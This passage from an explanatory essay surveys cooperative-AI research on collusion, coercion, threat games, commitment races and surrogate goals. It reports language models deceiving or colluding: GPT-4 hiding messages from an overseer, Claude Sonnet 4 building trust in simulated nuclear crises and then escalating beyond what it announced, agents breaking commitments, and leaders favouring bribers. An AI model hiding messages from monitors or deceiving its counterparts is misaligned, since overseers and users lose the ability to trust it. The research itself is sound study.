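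Enforcers have signalled that ignorance won't be much of an excuse. Daniel Glad, a senior criminal enforcement official at the Justice Department, said in May 2026 that "'The model did it' is not compliance." But he was describing what the department expects of a company's compliance programme, and a company can have a poor programme without breaking the law on price fixing.

### Why the Center's agenda left collusion out

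Clifton's research agenda lists destructive conflict, coercion and lasting social dilemmas as failures of cooperation. The list doesn't include collusion, and none of the agenda's seven sections discusses it. Clifton mentions outsiders briefly, suggesting that case studies of extortion might look at the damage to third parties.

The gap is easiest to see in Clifton's section on how AI systems might learn to solve social dilemmas. In his scheme, two agents agree on a *welfare function*, a formula that scores outcomes by how well both agents do. They then choose the behaviour with the highest score, watch each other for deviations, and punish any they find. One of the formulas adds up the two agents' results. If the agents are the two sellers in the cartel example, the sum is highest when they charge 6, and the scheme gives them a way to keep the price there. Clifton warns that punishing a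 deviation forever is dangerous and suggests training agents to be more forgiving, but Calvano's algorithms learned forgiving punishments on their own and used them to keep prices high.

The omission follows from Clifton's definition of cooperation failure, which counts only waste among the actors. If the buyers also count as actors, the lost 8 is an inefficiency, because another deal could leave all the buyers and sellers better off. But Clifton was mostly thinking of parties that can threaten or fight each other. He was also looking for catastrophes, and an organisation that wants to prevent enormous suffering has little reason to study overpriced petrol. It has less excuse for ignoring collusion between AI systems against the people supervising them, which could be catastrophic.

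### Collusion as one of three failure modes

The Cooperative AI Foundation's 2025 report filled this gap. Hammond wrote it with 43 co-authors, including Clifton, who helped to organise the work, and three of the authors of *Open Problems*. (Not all of them necessarily endorse everything in it.)

The report classifies failures by whether the agents have the same goal and whether other people want them to cooperate. In *miscoordination*, agents with the same goal fail to work together, as when two rescue robots search the same room. In *conflict*, agents with different goals fail to cooperate when cooperating would be better. *Collusion* is unwanted cooperation, typically in settings that depend on competition, such as markets. A successful cartel counts as cooperation under the 2020 definition but as a failure under the 2025 one.

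The report also uses "collusion" more broadly than economists usually do. Economists mostly have in mind rivals who would each be tempted to compete, but AI systems could also collude without that temptation, because they already share a goal that is bad for people. For example, many proposals for making AI safe have one system check another's work, and these may fail if the checker helps to hide mistakes. In an experiment that Hammond describes, GPT-4 sent another model hidden messages that an equally capable overseer missed 26% of the time. The figure was 18% for GPT-3.5, and the much older GPT-2 couldn't do it at all. These models are now obsolete, but the trend suggests that better language skills make secret cooperation easier.

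Harm to outsiders that doesn't undermine competition is less prominent in these agendas. If two villages build a dam that floods or dries out a third, there is no miscoordination or conflict between the builders, and their cooperation isn't collusion in the usual sense. The term "unwanted cooperation" could be stretched to include this case, but then somebody has to decide whose wishes count, just as somebody had to choose the agents in the original definition of joint welfare.

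### Whether the gains usually outweigh the harm

Dafoe and colleagues thought it plausible that, if cooperative skill were widely shared, the gains to those who cooperate would often outweigh the harm to outsiders. Price fixing normally harms outsiders more than it benefits the firms involved. In the simulated market that Calvano and Fish used, moving from competition to full collusion raises the two firms' combined profit by about 23 per round, while the market's demand formula implies that buyers lose about 39. Sharing the skill more widely among sellers would increase the harm, because sellers in more markets would know how to keep prices up.

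Buyers with good cooperative skills could try to pay the sellers to lower their price. In the cartel example, they could together pay the sellers 20 a round to charge 2 per unit. The sellers would earn 20 instead of 16, and the buyers would keep 12 instead of 8. The total would return to 32, but the buyers would still be 20 worse off than under competition. AI agents might make it easier to organise so many buyers, but none of these experiments tested that, because their buyers only responded to prices.

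However, cooperative skill also helps markets exist. Without trust or enforceable contracts, buyers and sellers might not trade, and the total in the example would be 0, compared with 24 in a market with a cartel. If the same skills made both the market and the cartel possible, they did more good than harm, even for the buyers, who get 8 instead of nothing. But in a market that already works well, teaching the sellers to cooperate better lowers the total from 32 to 24. So it is risky to infer the effect of new cooperative skills from the benefits of old ones.

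The evidence on pricing can't show whether cooperative skill does good overall, because researchers chose to study a kind of cooperation already known to be harmful. Nobody has compared these losses with the gains from better contracts, fewer disputes or faster negotiations over the same period. The experiments do show that harm to outsiders can't be treated as a minor side effect that wider access to the skills will fix. They also suggest that it is more useful to ask whether anybody depends on these particular parties staying independent than whether cooperation is good on average.

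## Why skills for cooperating also serve coercion

A cartel can harm its customers without involving them in its deal, but a threat has to involve its victim. It works only if the victim understands it, believes it and would rather give in than have it carried out. Making effective threats therefore requires many of the skills that help people reach agreements.

### By-product or failure

Dafoe and colleagues define coercion as an effort "to get something from another through threats or the use of force", and they treat skill at it as a by-product of research on cooperation. Greater skill at coercion may move wealth to people who don't deserve it, expose society to threats and violence, and lead people to use coercion more often. Cooperation at least benefits those who take part, which coercion doesn't guarantee.

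Clifton lists coercion alongside war as a failure of cooperation, since one party threatens the other when they could have settled peacefully. This suggests that better cooperation should reduce coercion, while Dafoe and colleagues feared that it might increase it. Both could be right, since the same skill can make agreements easier to reach and threats easier to make. Treating coercion as a by-product of cooperative skills leads researchers to study how each new skill could be misused, while treating it as a failure of cooperation leads them to study which situations end in threats.

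### The coercive uses of four skills

Dafoe and colleagues go through the four skills that make up cooperative competence and find a coercive use for each.

Understanding other people makes it easier to offer them something they want and to find out what they are afraid of losing. A landlord who learns that a tenant has to live near a hospital can offer a longer lease, or can threaten eviction unless the tenant pays more. Machiavelli and Sun Tzu both advised learning an adversary's abilities and intentions. Knowledge isn't enough by itself, though. Cosentino and colleagues told negotiating agents what the other side wanted, and the agents gained no reliable advantage, although the experiment involved offers, not threats.

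Communication is harder when interests partly conflict, because each side has reasons to lie. An agent has to learn to send messages that others accept as honest and to tell honest messages from false ones, but a good liar needs the same two abilities.

In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), three language models played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. Each turn, every model announced what it would do and then secretly chose an action, which could be different. At low levels of escalation, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 kept to its announcements 84% of the time. At middle levels, 70% of its actions were more aggressive than announced, and at high levels 60% were. Payne thinks the model deliberately built trust in order to exploit it. The model may simply have become more aggressive as the crises got worse, but either way its early honesty made its later announcements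 more misleading.

How often models keep their word depends a great deal on the situation. In the experiments in *When Agents Lie* (2026), copies of one model played a game together for ten rounds, stating what they would do before they did it. These are the average shares of commitments that they broke:

| Game | GPT | Claude | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diners who split a restaurant bill equally | 97% | 27% | 98% |
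| A bar that is pleasant only if it isn't crowded | 49% | 37% | 99% |
| A shared resource that overuse can ruin | 74% | 54% | 10% |
| A task that one volunteer must do for everyone | 29% | 62% | 66% |

The Llama agents broke almost all their commitments about the bar but only a tenth of those about the shared resource. A low rate of broken commitments doesn't always mean cooperation, because an agent that announces a selfish choice and then makes it has kept its commitment. In a public goods game, GPT agents broke 97% of their commitments in the first round and 5% in the last. They may have started to contribute as promised, or stopped promising to contribute.

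*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) assigned each agent a public promise instead of letting it make its own, so that every model faced the same temptations. Leading models easily broke these promises when they gained by it. Breaking a promise someone else made for you is arguably a lesser fault than breaking your own, so the experiment measures selfishness better than dishonesty.

Promises and threats are most alike as commitments. Both have the form "if you do this, I will do that", but they differ in whether the other party wants "that" to happen. In *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the economist Thomas Schelling distinguished coercion from taking something by force. Violence coerces only if the victim expects it and can avoid it by giving in, so every threat includes a promise not to carry it out if the victim complies. A kidnapper whom nobody trusts to release the hostage will have trouble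 collecting a ransom.

Someone who knows how to design institutions that help people cooperate may also know how to design ones that make people obey, or how to turn existing institutions to the advantage of a few. For example, a system that records whether people keep their promises can also be used to record who disobeys.

### Why it is hard to teach one without the other

Cooperation also relies partly on coercion. Dafoe and colleagues mention legal contracts, in which people agree to a penalty if they break the deal.

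Suppose both players in Clifton's Prisoner's Dilemma sign a contract that deducts two points from anyone who defects. Defecting would otherwise gain a player one point, but now it loses one, so both cooperate and each gets −1 instead of −2. The penalty changes their behavior without being applied, just as a threat works without being carried out when the victim gives in.

Dafoe and colleagues add that coercive power can do good when the right people hold it. Parents hold back children who are about to run into the road, and many people think a working state needs a monopoly on violence. So the effect of coercive skill, like that of cooperative skill, depends on who has it.

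The agendas also point to rivalry between groups as one of the main ways cooperation develops. Football players, for example, learn to pass because another team is trying to take the ball. As one team improves, so do its opponents, so both keep facing slightly harder problems. Researchers might therefore train AI agents to cooperate by putting them in competing teams. But competition also teaches football players to tackle, and agents trained this way may learn to coerce as well as cooperate.

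The example of contracts is convincing, but it shows only that *somebody* must be able to punish. Most people keep their contracts without the power to fine anyone, so an AI agent could perhaps cooperate well under rules that others enforce. The argument from rivalry would apply to every agent that learned to cooperate through competition, but it is more speculative. Dafoe and colleagues say only that competition may be a valuable way to teach cooperation, and they ask whether researchers could separate cooperative skills from coercive ones.

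### Punishment among language-model agents

Experiments with people support the idea that punishment sustains cooperation. According to *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), letting human players in a public goods game pay to punish each other raises their contributions in the final round by about twelve tokens. Language-model agents in the same game contributed slightly less when they could punish, whatever the size of the model. The amount of punishment an agent received in one round was also almost unrelated to the amount it gave in the next.

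An agent that punishes another gives something up to do so, so each agent would prefer that others do the punishing. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues call this a second-order dilemma, because getting agents to punish raises the same problem as getting them to contribute.

The severity of punishment matters too. In the simulated societies of *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies* (2025), defectors took over by the second iteration when the language model set the severity of punishments. When the experimenters instead fixed the penalty at several times the punisher's own loss from imposing it, cooperative strategies could take over. Because the experimenters had assigned each agent a strategy, the results are better evidence of how large a penalty has to be than of whether language models are inclined to punish.

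A group can also put one member in charge of punishing. In *When Transparency Backfires*, Baltaji and Varshney (2026) ran 4,320 such games, each with five players and 15 rounds. Every player received 10 points a round and could contribute to a common pool. A leader could fine the other players, who could offer the leader points along with a private note.

Leaders running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna gave smaller fines to free riders who had offered them bribes, even when instructed to put the group's earnings first. In groups running on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5, members rarely offered the leader bribes, but leaders judged punishments so badly that the punishments eroded the gains from cooperation.

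This can easily happen under the rules of the game. In one version, each contributed point gives half a point to each of the five players, or 2.5 points in total, so the group gains 1.5. Each point of fines destroys one point, so fining is worthwhile for the group only if each point of fines brings in at least two thirds of a point in extra contributions. In the version with the lowest return, a contributed point gives each player 0.3 points, so each point of fines has to bring in at least two points in extra contributions. A bribe transfers points from the briber to the leader without directly destroying any, but it does harm by changing how the leader punishes, and so how much people contribute.

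Baltaji and Varshney also tested whether openness would help, by showing all players a history of contributions, offers to the leader and fines. The results were mixed. When they planted a free rider who always offered the leader a minimal bribe, openness significantly reduced the group's earnings. Perhaps the other players saw the free rider go unpunished and lost their reason to contribute. Both models are small and inexpensive, and stronger models might make better leaders. But these leaders weren't told to be corrupt or harsh, and their power to punish still did much less good than it could have.

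### Extortion as a game

Clifton analyses extortion as a game between a threatener, who can commit to a threat, and a target, who can commit to giving in or refusing. If the target refuses, the threatener carries out the threat. The target's payoff comes first:

| | Threat | No threat |
|---|---|---|
| **Target gives in** | −5, 5 | 0, 0 |
| **Target refuses** | −10, −2 | 0, 0 |

If neither player chooses at random, there are two equilibria. In one, the threatener makes a threat and the target gives in. The target would lose 10 instead of 5 by refusing, and the threatener would give up a gain of 5 by not making the threat. In the other, the threatener makes no threat because it expects the target to refuse, and it would then lose 2. Both do worst when each acts as if its preferred equilibrium applied. The threatener then makes a threat, the target refuses, and the threatener loses 2 while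 the target loses 10.

The peaceful equilibrium is not very secure, because it depends only on the threatener expecting the target to refuse. Planning to refuse gains the target nothing if no threat comes and loses it 5 points if one does, so a target who thinks a threat is at all possible does better by planning to give in. If the target gives in with probability q, a threat is worth 5q − 2(1 − q) to the threatener, which is positive when q is above 2/7. A *target* therefore has good reason to want believable commitments, since it has to convince threateners that it would refuse at least five times out of seven, or about 71% of the time.

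### What makes a threat believable

The table assumes that the threatener has already committed to the threat. Suppose instead that the threatener can wait for the target's answer before deciding whether to carry out the threat, and that backing down has a payoff of 0. If the target refuses, carrying out the threat has a payoff of −2, so a rational threatener backs down. The target can predict this and refuses, so the threat is useless. Such a threat, if made only once, doesn't meet game theorists' standard of *subgame perfection*, which requires a plan to make sense at every point the game could reach.

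Clifton describes several ways to make such a threat credible. One is for the threatener to arrange a penalty for backing down. If the threatener would lose 3 by backing down but only 2 by carrying out the threat, carrying it out becomes the better choice, and the target has good reason to give in. The threatener then gains 5 and never loses the 3. A fine for breaking a contract works the same way, and nobody pays it if the contract is kept. But Clifton points out that the law will usually enforce a contract, whereas it won't let a blackmailer ask to go to prison for failing to carry out a threat. He asks how much would change if anybody could make any commitment they liked.

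Threateners can also build a reputation for following through. Suppose a gang meets a new victim in every round, and victims give in only if the gang has never backed down. The gang loses 2 now by carrying out a threat but gains 5 in every later round. If it values each round at δ times the one before, carrying out the threat is worthwhile when 5δ/(1 − δ) > 2, or δ > 2/7. With these payoffs, extortion takes less patience than price fixing, since two cartel members need a δ above 1/2 to resist undercutting each other.

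Temperament can also make people willing to carry out threats at their own expense. In the ultimatum game, for example, people typically reject an unfair share of the money even though this leaves them with nothing. Clifton thinks AI systems might acquire similar habits if humans help make their decisions or if the systems learn alongside other agents.

### Extortion that wastes nothing

When the target gives in to a threat, 5 points move from the target to the threatener, and their payoffs still add up to 0, as they do when there is no threat. A refused threat leaves the two 12 points worse off in total. Extortion that always succeeds is efficient in the economist's sense, because no other outcome in the table would help one party without hurting the other.

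Clifton defines a cooperation failure as a potentially catastrophic *inefficiency* and counts extortion as an example. But the inefficiency he describes comes from carrying out threats, which harms the threatener as well as the target. Judged by efficiency, a clumsy extortionist whose victims sometimes refuse would count as a failure of cooperation, but a skilful one whose victims always give in would not. Dafoe and colleagues object to undeserved transfers as such, so their objection covers both cases.

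A defender of the efficiency test could reply that real extortion causes losses the table leaves out. Threateners spend money on making threats, and targets spend money on protecting themselves. Some targets will also refuse to give in. If one in ten refuses, the two sides together lose an average of 1.2 points. But a more skilful threatener would reduce these losses, while a target who gave in would still lose 5 points.

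Leaving out successful extortion makes some sense for an organisation that mainly wants to prevent suffering, because the worst suffering comes from threats that somebody carries out. Clifton then uses this game to introduce surrogate goals, which are meant to make such threats harmless. But successful threats also encourage people to make more threats, some of which will fail.

### Commitment races

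If commitments decide who wins, agents benefit from making them early. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, discusses agents he calls "consequentialists", who choose actions only by their expected consequences. Such an agent doesn't care whether someone's bad behavior created its situation. If a blackmailer has already made it impossible for himself to back down, the agent compares −5 for paying with −10 for refusing, and pays. Everyone who deals with such agents therefore has a reason to commit before the agents do.

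The target can join the race by committing to refuse. If the threatener learns of this in time, it makes no threat. If both have already committed, they get −10 and −2, although both would have preferred no threat. Hurried commitments are also more likely to be bad, because the agent has had less time to think about what others might do.

Clifton asks whether transparency would ease or worsen races to commit first. A country that watches its rival closely can probably detect work on a doomsday device before making any commitment of its own. But a driver in the game of Chicken has less reason to throw out the steering wheel if the other driver can't see it happen.

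A simple example shows both effects. Suppose each driver plans to throw out the steering wheel at a random moment during a ten-second approach, but won't do so after noticing that the other already has. If noticing takes one second, both throw out their wheels in 19% of games. If it takes a tenth of a second, the figure falls to 2%. But going first is more valuable when the other driver is sure to notice. If both drivers respond by choosing a random moment in the first second instead, the figure returns to 19%. Greater transparency therefore makes the game safer only if the time in which drivers act shrinks by a smaller factor than the time they take to notice.

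Commitment races have turned out to be hard to reason about. The essay *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* presents a solution that superintelligent AI might use, which originally relied on not simulating the other side before committing. In April 2025 its author added a note expressing doubts and, three days later, another reporting a potentially fatal flaw. The author still thought the idea might stop a small clash between commitments from growing into a disaster. One essay proves little about what a superintelligent system could do, but it shows how a person can be confident about a commitment problem and then find a mistake.

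### The warning about research itself

The first of Clifton's two warnings in section 2.5 of his agenda was that research on credible commitment might help people who make threats.

The openness that lets programs cooperate by reading each other's code would also let a blackmailer send a program that does damage unless it receives a payment, and the target could read the code to check that the threat was real. Targets could use the same research to write programs that never pay. The number of successful threats could then rise or fall, depending on who commits first and who sees whose program. Dafoe and colleagues hoped that gains in coercive skill on both sides would largely cancel out, but in a commitment race, equally skilled sides can end up with the worst outcome.

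Clifton also warns that idealised models of rationality may have done harm in the Cold War, and cites the journalist Fred Kaplan. In an article for *Slate*, Kaplan describes how President Lyndon Johnson and his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, adopted Schelling's idea of coercive warfare early in 1964. Schelling argued that "the power to hurt is bargaining power". His theory implied that the United States could hurt North Vietnam until its leaders decided that giving in was better than suffering more. They didn't give in, and the war lasted until 1975.

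Military Strategy Magazine's *On Schelling and the Fallacy of Positive Doctrines* criticizes Schelling for treating war as a series of rational decisions and deliberately leaving out irrational forces such as fear and passion. In the threat game, this would be like assuming the target's payoffs are −5 and −10 when the target would rather suffer almost anything than give in. The threatener then makes a threat that looks worthwhile and ends up having to carry it out.

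It is harder to say how much the theory is to blame. According to Kaplan, Johnson and McNamara were already looking for ways to step up military action, so they might have bombed North Vietnam without the theory. Clifton suggests studying how formal research has influenced important decisions, or failed to, and lists game theory in geopolitics as a case. He also calls the study of the dangers of this research "a critical research direction".

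### Threats between language models

In 2020 nobody knew how AI agents would use threats against each other or respond to them. Payne's simulated nuclear crises provide some evidence. Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash played 329 turns in total, choosing from 30 actions that ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne occasionally replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one to simulate an accident, and the opponent couldn't tell that it was accidental.

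Threats mostly failed. Payne counted 268 nuclear-level actions, including alerts and warnings as well as attacks, where he could observe the opponent's next move. The opponent became less aggressive after only 25% of them, and after 18% of those at the level where countries begin to use nuclear weapons. The list of actions also included eight concessions, but no model chose any of them in any game. The mildest action any model took was to return to the starting line, which made up about 7% of choices.

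These models seem to have been much better at making threats than at giving in to them. In Clifton's game, the players get payoffs of −10 and −2 when one makes a threat and the other refuses to give in. But each of Payne's games ended with a winner and a loser, which encouraged stubbornness because a model had less to gain from compromise than a real government would.

Models that seemed peaceful in some games were aggressive in others. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games against other models. It usually promised restraint and kept its word, so its opponents learned that they could safely escalate. In games with a deadline, it won six out of eight, and its median peak escalation level rose from 175 to 900, on a scale where 450 means using nuclear weapons and 1,000 means all-out nuclear war. Anyone who tested it only without deadlines would have badly misjudged it.

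Payne also concludes that conflict speeds up when both sides find each other credible, which would weaken the hope that better commitments will bring peace. The evidence for this conclusion is weak. When Claude played against a copy of itself, each side found the other highly credible, and the game ended in seven turns. Two copies of GPT-5.2 also found each other highly credible, but their game lasted 40 turns. Two copies of Gemini, which didn't trust each other, finished in nine. Each pair played only one game, so the differences could easily come from the models or from chance.

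Coercion can also fail when the stakes are small. Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026) found in *Inter-Agent Influence* that agents told to coerce the other side when negotiating a meeting time got their preferred slot in 53.5% of runs, while 44.7% of runs ended with no meeting.

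## Proposals for keeping the cooperative uses and limiting the coercive ones

Researchers who want AI agents to make agreements without also making threats can look for skills that help cooperation more than coercion, as Dafoe and colleagues did in *Open Problems*. Researchers can also accept that agents will make some threats and try to make those threats harmless, and Clifton's agenda includes a plan for doing so.

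### Talk and honesty

Dafoe and colleagues list their proposals in a few sentences at the end of their discussion of downsides and word most of them as guesses or questions.

One is *cheap talk*, communication that binds nobody and does not directly affect anyone's payoff. They think it plausibly favours cooperation because a listener can ignore a channel that does more harm than good. This only loosely limits what a liar can take. If an agent gains 1 from each of a partner's 99 honest messages and then loses 50 to a lie, it is still 49 ahead and was right to listen, even though the lie took about half of its gains.

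Ignoring a message also doesn't help against a threatener who is already committed. In Clifton's threat game, a target who ignores such a threat loses 10. The target would have done better with no communication channel, because nobody gains by threatening someone who can't hear the threat. And customers can't protect themselves by ignoring a conversation between sellers, since they aren't part of it.

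Dafoe and colleagues also suggest tools that may help agents tell the truth more than they help them lie: trusted mediators, reputation systems, hardware that can verify observations, and norms against lying. For example, tamper-proof recordings from a self-driving car's sensors could show who caused an accident. Such tools might prevent some of the wars that start because neither side can prove its strength.

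A norm against lying rules out bluffs but not sincere threats. Suppose a criminal locks a company's files, which are worth 10 to the company, and the company thinks it has only a 30% chance of getting them back if it pays. It will pay at most 3. If a trusted mediator holds the money until the criminal restores the files, the company will pay up to 10. The mediator prevents fraud but makes extortion more than three times as profitable. Verifying hardware could likewise help a driver in the game of Chicken prove that he has thrown out his steering wheel.

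Elsewhere, *Open Problems* describes a more promising tool, *structured transparency*, which lets others use information for one narrow purpose while keeping the rest private. With the right cryptography, a buyer and a seller could find out whether any price suits them both without revealing the most the buyer would pay or the least the seller would accept. Each would then learn less about the other's weaknesses than in an ordinary negotiation. But a cartel could use the same methods to check that its members were keeping to the agreed price.

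### Commitments that need everyone's consent

Dafoe and colleagues ask whether *multilateral* commitments, which take effect only if several parties consent, favour cooperation more than *unilateral* ones, which an agent can make alone. A legal contract is multilateral, whereas a blackmailer can make it impossible for himself to back down without the consent of his victim, who would be very unlikely to give it.

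A cartel contract passes this test because every party to it consents, but the buyers, who lose more than the sellers gain, are not parties to it. Courts protect buyers by refusing to enforce such contracts. Dafoe and colleagues note that "smart contracts", programs that carry out an agreement automatically, can bind people without a central authority. That is useful where courts are weak or corrupt, but it also lets cartels enforce agreements that a court would have refused to enforce.

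Consent can also fail to protect the signatories. A threatener can commit to a threat first and then offer the target a contract to pay 5 to be left alone. The target signs because losing 5 is better than losing 10. Many legal systems release people from contracts they signed under duress, but a program that checks only for signatures would not.

It is also hard to allow cooperative commitments while forbidding coercive ones. Dafoe and colleagues give the example of an agreement among US states to award their electoral votes to the winner of the national popular vote. Each state passes its own law, which takes effect only once enough other states have done the same. Together these unilateral commitments work like a multilateral one. But a device that can enforce "I will do this if you do" can usually also enforce "I will hurt you unless you pay", so whoever runs it has to look at what people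 are committing to.

Consent is still the best of these safeguards. It protects everyone who signs an agreement, provided nobody threatened them beforehand, but someone has to speak for the people who don't sign.

### Surrogate goals

The Center on Long-Term Risk's answer was the *surrogate goal*, a harmless goal that an agent adopts so that others threaten it instead of what the agent really values. According to the center's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work there in 2016, and Tobias Baumann named it in a blog post in 2017.

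Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, illustrate surrogate goals with two business rivals. Alice tells Bob to leave the local market or she will spend $100 on adverts attacking him. If he refuses and she carries out the threat, she loses the money and his business suffers. Bob could instead leave the decision to an AI agent that he has made care as much about Alice burning $100 of her own money as about the adverts. Alice can then threaten to burn the money with the same chance of getting her way, but Bob loses nothing if the agent refuses and she goes ahead.

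Clifton models this by adding a column to his threat game. The payoffs are those of the target, the target's representative and the threatener, in that order:

| | Threat to true goal | Threat to surrogate goal | No threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Representative gives in** | −5, −5, 5 | −5, −5, 5 | 0, 0, 0 |
| **Representative refuses** | −10, −10, −2 | 0, −10, −1.9 | 0, 0, 0 |

The target commits to acting through a representative that treats a loss of the surrogate goal as seriously as a real loss. This gives the threatener a small reason to threaten the surrogate goal instead of the real one. It gains 5 from either threat if the representative gives in, but if the representative refuses, it loses 1.9 by carrying out the surrogate threat and 2 by carrying out the real one. When the surrogate threat is carried out, the target loses nothing instead of 10.

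If one representative in ten refuses, the target's average loss from a threat falls only from 5.5 to 4.5, because a target whose representative gives in still loses 5. Threats also become slightly more attractive, since they are now worth making when the chance of giving in is above 27.5%, compared with 28.6% before. Surrogate goals are therefore a poor defence against extortion, but they protect well against the damage when someone carries out a threat. That trade-off is sensible for an organisation worried about threats to cause enormous suffering.

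A surrogate goal leaves the threatener no worse off, so unlike a commitment never to give in, it gives the threatener no new reason to commit first. It also doesn't require working out who has the stronger bargaining position, whereas an offer to pay Alice to go away would.

### How surrogate goals can fail

The threatener has to believe the surrogate goal is real. Clifton expects this to be difficult, because advanced AI systems probably won't have goals that others can easily identify. He suggests *zero-knowledge proofs*, cryptographic methods for proving a statement without revealing anything else. An agent might use one to prove what its surrogate goal is without revealing how it would respond to a threat.

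The representative also has to give in about as often as the target would have. Suppose it would give in to 80% of real threats but only 50% of surrogate ones, because it knows surrogate threats are harmless. A real threat is then worth 3.6 to the threatener on average and a surrogate threat only 1.55, so the threatener goes back to real threats.

In the version with Alice and Bob, both threats cost Alice the same, so she may still choose the harmful one. Bob could make his agent a little less likely to give in to real threats. But if Alice hasn't noticed the surrogate goal, she will threaten his business anyway, and his agent will refuse more often.

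Clifton points out that an agent that has come to care about its surrogate goal might adopt a second one to protect the first, then a third to protect the second. Each new goal has to be more attractive to threaten than the last, so the agent might end up giving away much more than it would with a single surrogate goal.

The method also assumes that the threatener harms people only to get something from them. A threatener who enjoys hurting Bob has no reason to burn money instead.

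### Safe Pareto improvements

Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer later developed a more general theory in a paper whose journal version appeared in 2022. The paper introduced safe Pareto improvements, which DiGiovanni now studies at the Center.

"Safe" means that nobody ends up worse off, however the parties would otherwise have played. It is often unclear how they would have played. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) gives the example of someone who can either let Alice and Bob play Chicken or give them $5 each. Which option is better depends on how the two would play Chicken. If each expects the other to swerve, they may both turn down a compromise that would have saved them from a crash.

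The theory avoids this by comparing games with the same structure, meaning that the payoffs in one can be turned into those in the other by multiplying each player's payoffs by a positive number and adding a constant. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) assumes that players treat such games alike after ruling out any action that is always worse than another. If every outcome in the new game is better for both players than the matching outcome in the old one, both should prefer the new game, even if they disagree about what will happen.

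Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, show how this could work in a version of Chicken:

| | Original payoffs | New payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| Only player 1 dares | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| Only player 2 dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

In the original game player 2 can also concede, which gives player 1 a payoff of 8 and herself 0. Swerving is always better for her, so she would never concede without a deal, but the two can make conceding part of one. They agree in advance what they will do for each combination of "dare" and "swerve", and then each secretly writes down one of the two words. If only player 1 writes "dare", player 2 concedes and player 1 gives her 3 of the 8, which leaves them with 5 and 3. If both write "dare", they draw lots and crash 5 times out of 12; otherwise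 they both swerve.

Every new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5, so neither player has a reason to be bolder or more timid than before. In the equilibrium where they choose at random, each still dares one time in six, but their average payoff rises from 2.67 to 3.83.

This example depends on player 2 having a useless action that a deal can use. Plain Chicken has no useless actions. In such games, most of the methods researchers had already studied offer no safe improvement except, in some cases, a simple one where every new outcome beats every old one. Sauerberg and Oesterheld therefore added other tools, including payments between players, promises to destroy some of one's own winnings, and contracts with outsiders.

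The most surprising proposal is the contract with an outsider. If the concession is removed from the example, every outcome except a crash gives the players 6 in total, while a crash gives them −18. The players agree that whenever both write "dare", they will pay an outsider the 24 they save by not crashing. An outsider who expects each player to dare one time in six will pay up to 24/36, or 0.67, for this contract. At that price, the players' average total rises from 5.33 to 6, the most they could get. The contract is like insurance in reverse, since the players receive money at the start and pay when things go badly. But the outsider profits when both players are reckless, so the scheme requires that the outsider can't influence them.

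Sauerberg and Oesterheld then generated 50,000 random two-player games of each size from three to nine actions per player. Payments and the destruction of winnings substantially increased the share of games that had a safe improvement. Payments also tended to make it harder to agree on which improvement to use, because players can divide the gains in more ways. This partly brings back the original bargaining problem, though less is at stake if the players can fall back on the original game.

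The term "Pareto improvement" can also mislead, because it refers only to outcomes for the players. Two sellers in a price war could agree to simulate the war and divide their profits according to the result, without cutting prices. Both would save money, but their customers would lose the low prices. Safe Pareto improvements pass the consent test but, like a cartel contract, can harm people who never agreed to them.

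### Whether parties would agree to them

Some parties may reject a change even if it would benefit everyone. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024), DiGiovanni, Clifton and Nicolas Macé studied agents that act through programs that can read each other. These programs "renegotiate" by bargaining as they otherwise would have and, if the result is wasteful, looking for one that both agents prefer.

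The Center on Long-Term Risk's 2026 agenda gives an example in which two AI systems negotiate over the values of a more powerful successor. One demands half the influence, while the other demands 80% and will set off a doomsday device if refused. If they can renegotiate, they make the same demands and still fail to agree, but they fight for control without the device. This improvement is very modest, which may be why it is plausible, and it doesn't require either side to accept the other's idea of fairness.

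DiGiovanni and his co-authors proved that, under certain assumptions about what agents believe, each agent would choose such a program for itself. The program could also limit an agent's loss to what it would have lost by giving in completely. But the agents have to verify how each other's programs would have behaved in other circumstances, which is much harder than watching what the programs do.

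The agenda also distinguishes two ways of checking that nobody has become greedier. One is whether an agent's demands would be the same if the other side hadn't taken part. The other is whether they would be the same if the agent had known from the start that the other side wouldn't take part. An agent might demand 60% whatever the other side does, but would have demanded 50% if it hadn't expected conflict to do little damage. It would pass the first check but fail the second. The Center hasn't settled which check is necessary. The second seems closer to what a wary opponent would care about, since the opponent loses the same extra 10% whenever the agent decided to demand it.

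The timing of a surrogate goal could matter too. An agent that adopts one before making any demands still has something to lose when it makes them, but an agent that makes demands first can be reckless because it knows it will be safe later. A developer might also accidentally prevent an AI system from adopting a surrogate goal. The Center imagines a rule that an AI system must never change its values without human approval, followed by a war that leaves no humans to give it. It suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the system can't reach any humans. Many safety researchers would be reluctant to let an AI system decide when such an exception applies.

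### Tests on language models

Oesterheld, Clifton and colleagues tested whether language models can act on a surrogate goal. They built 101 scenarios in which somebody threatens the user. Each scenario had three versions: an ordinary threat, a threat to burn the same amount of money, and a pointless threat, such as spending the money on pineapple pizzas. A model succeeded if it gave in to threats to burn money as often as it had to ordinary threats before it was given the surrogate goal. They asked each model about each scenario 20 times.

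They compared a written instruction, extra training on examples, and a three-step method. In the three-step method, a model first decides whether a message threatens the surrogate goal. If so, it translates the message into an ordinary threat. It then answers the translated version in a fresh conversation that doesn't mention surrogate goals, so knowing that the threat is harmless can't influence its answer. In a fourth variant, they trained a model for the translation step.

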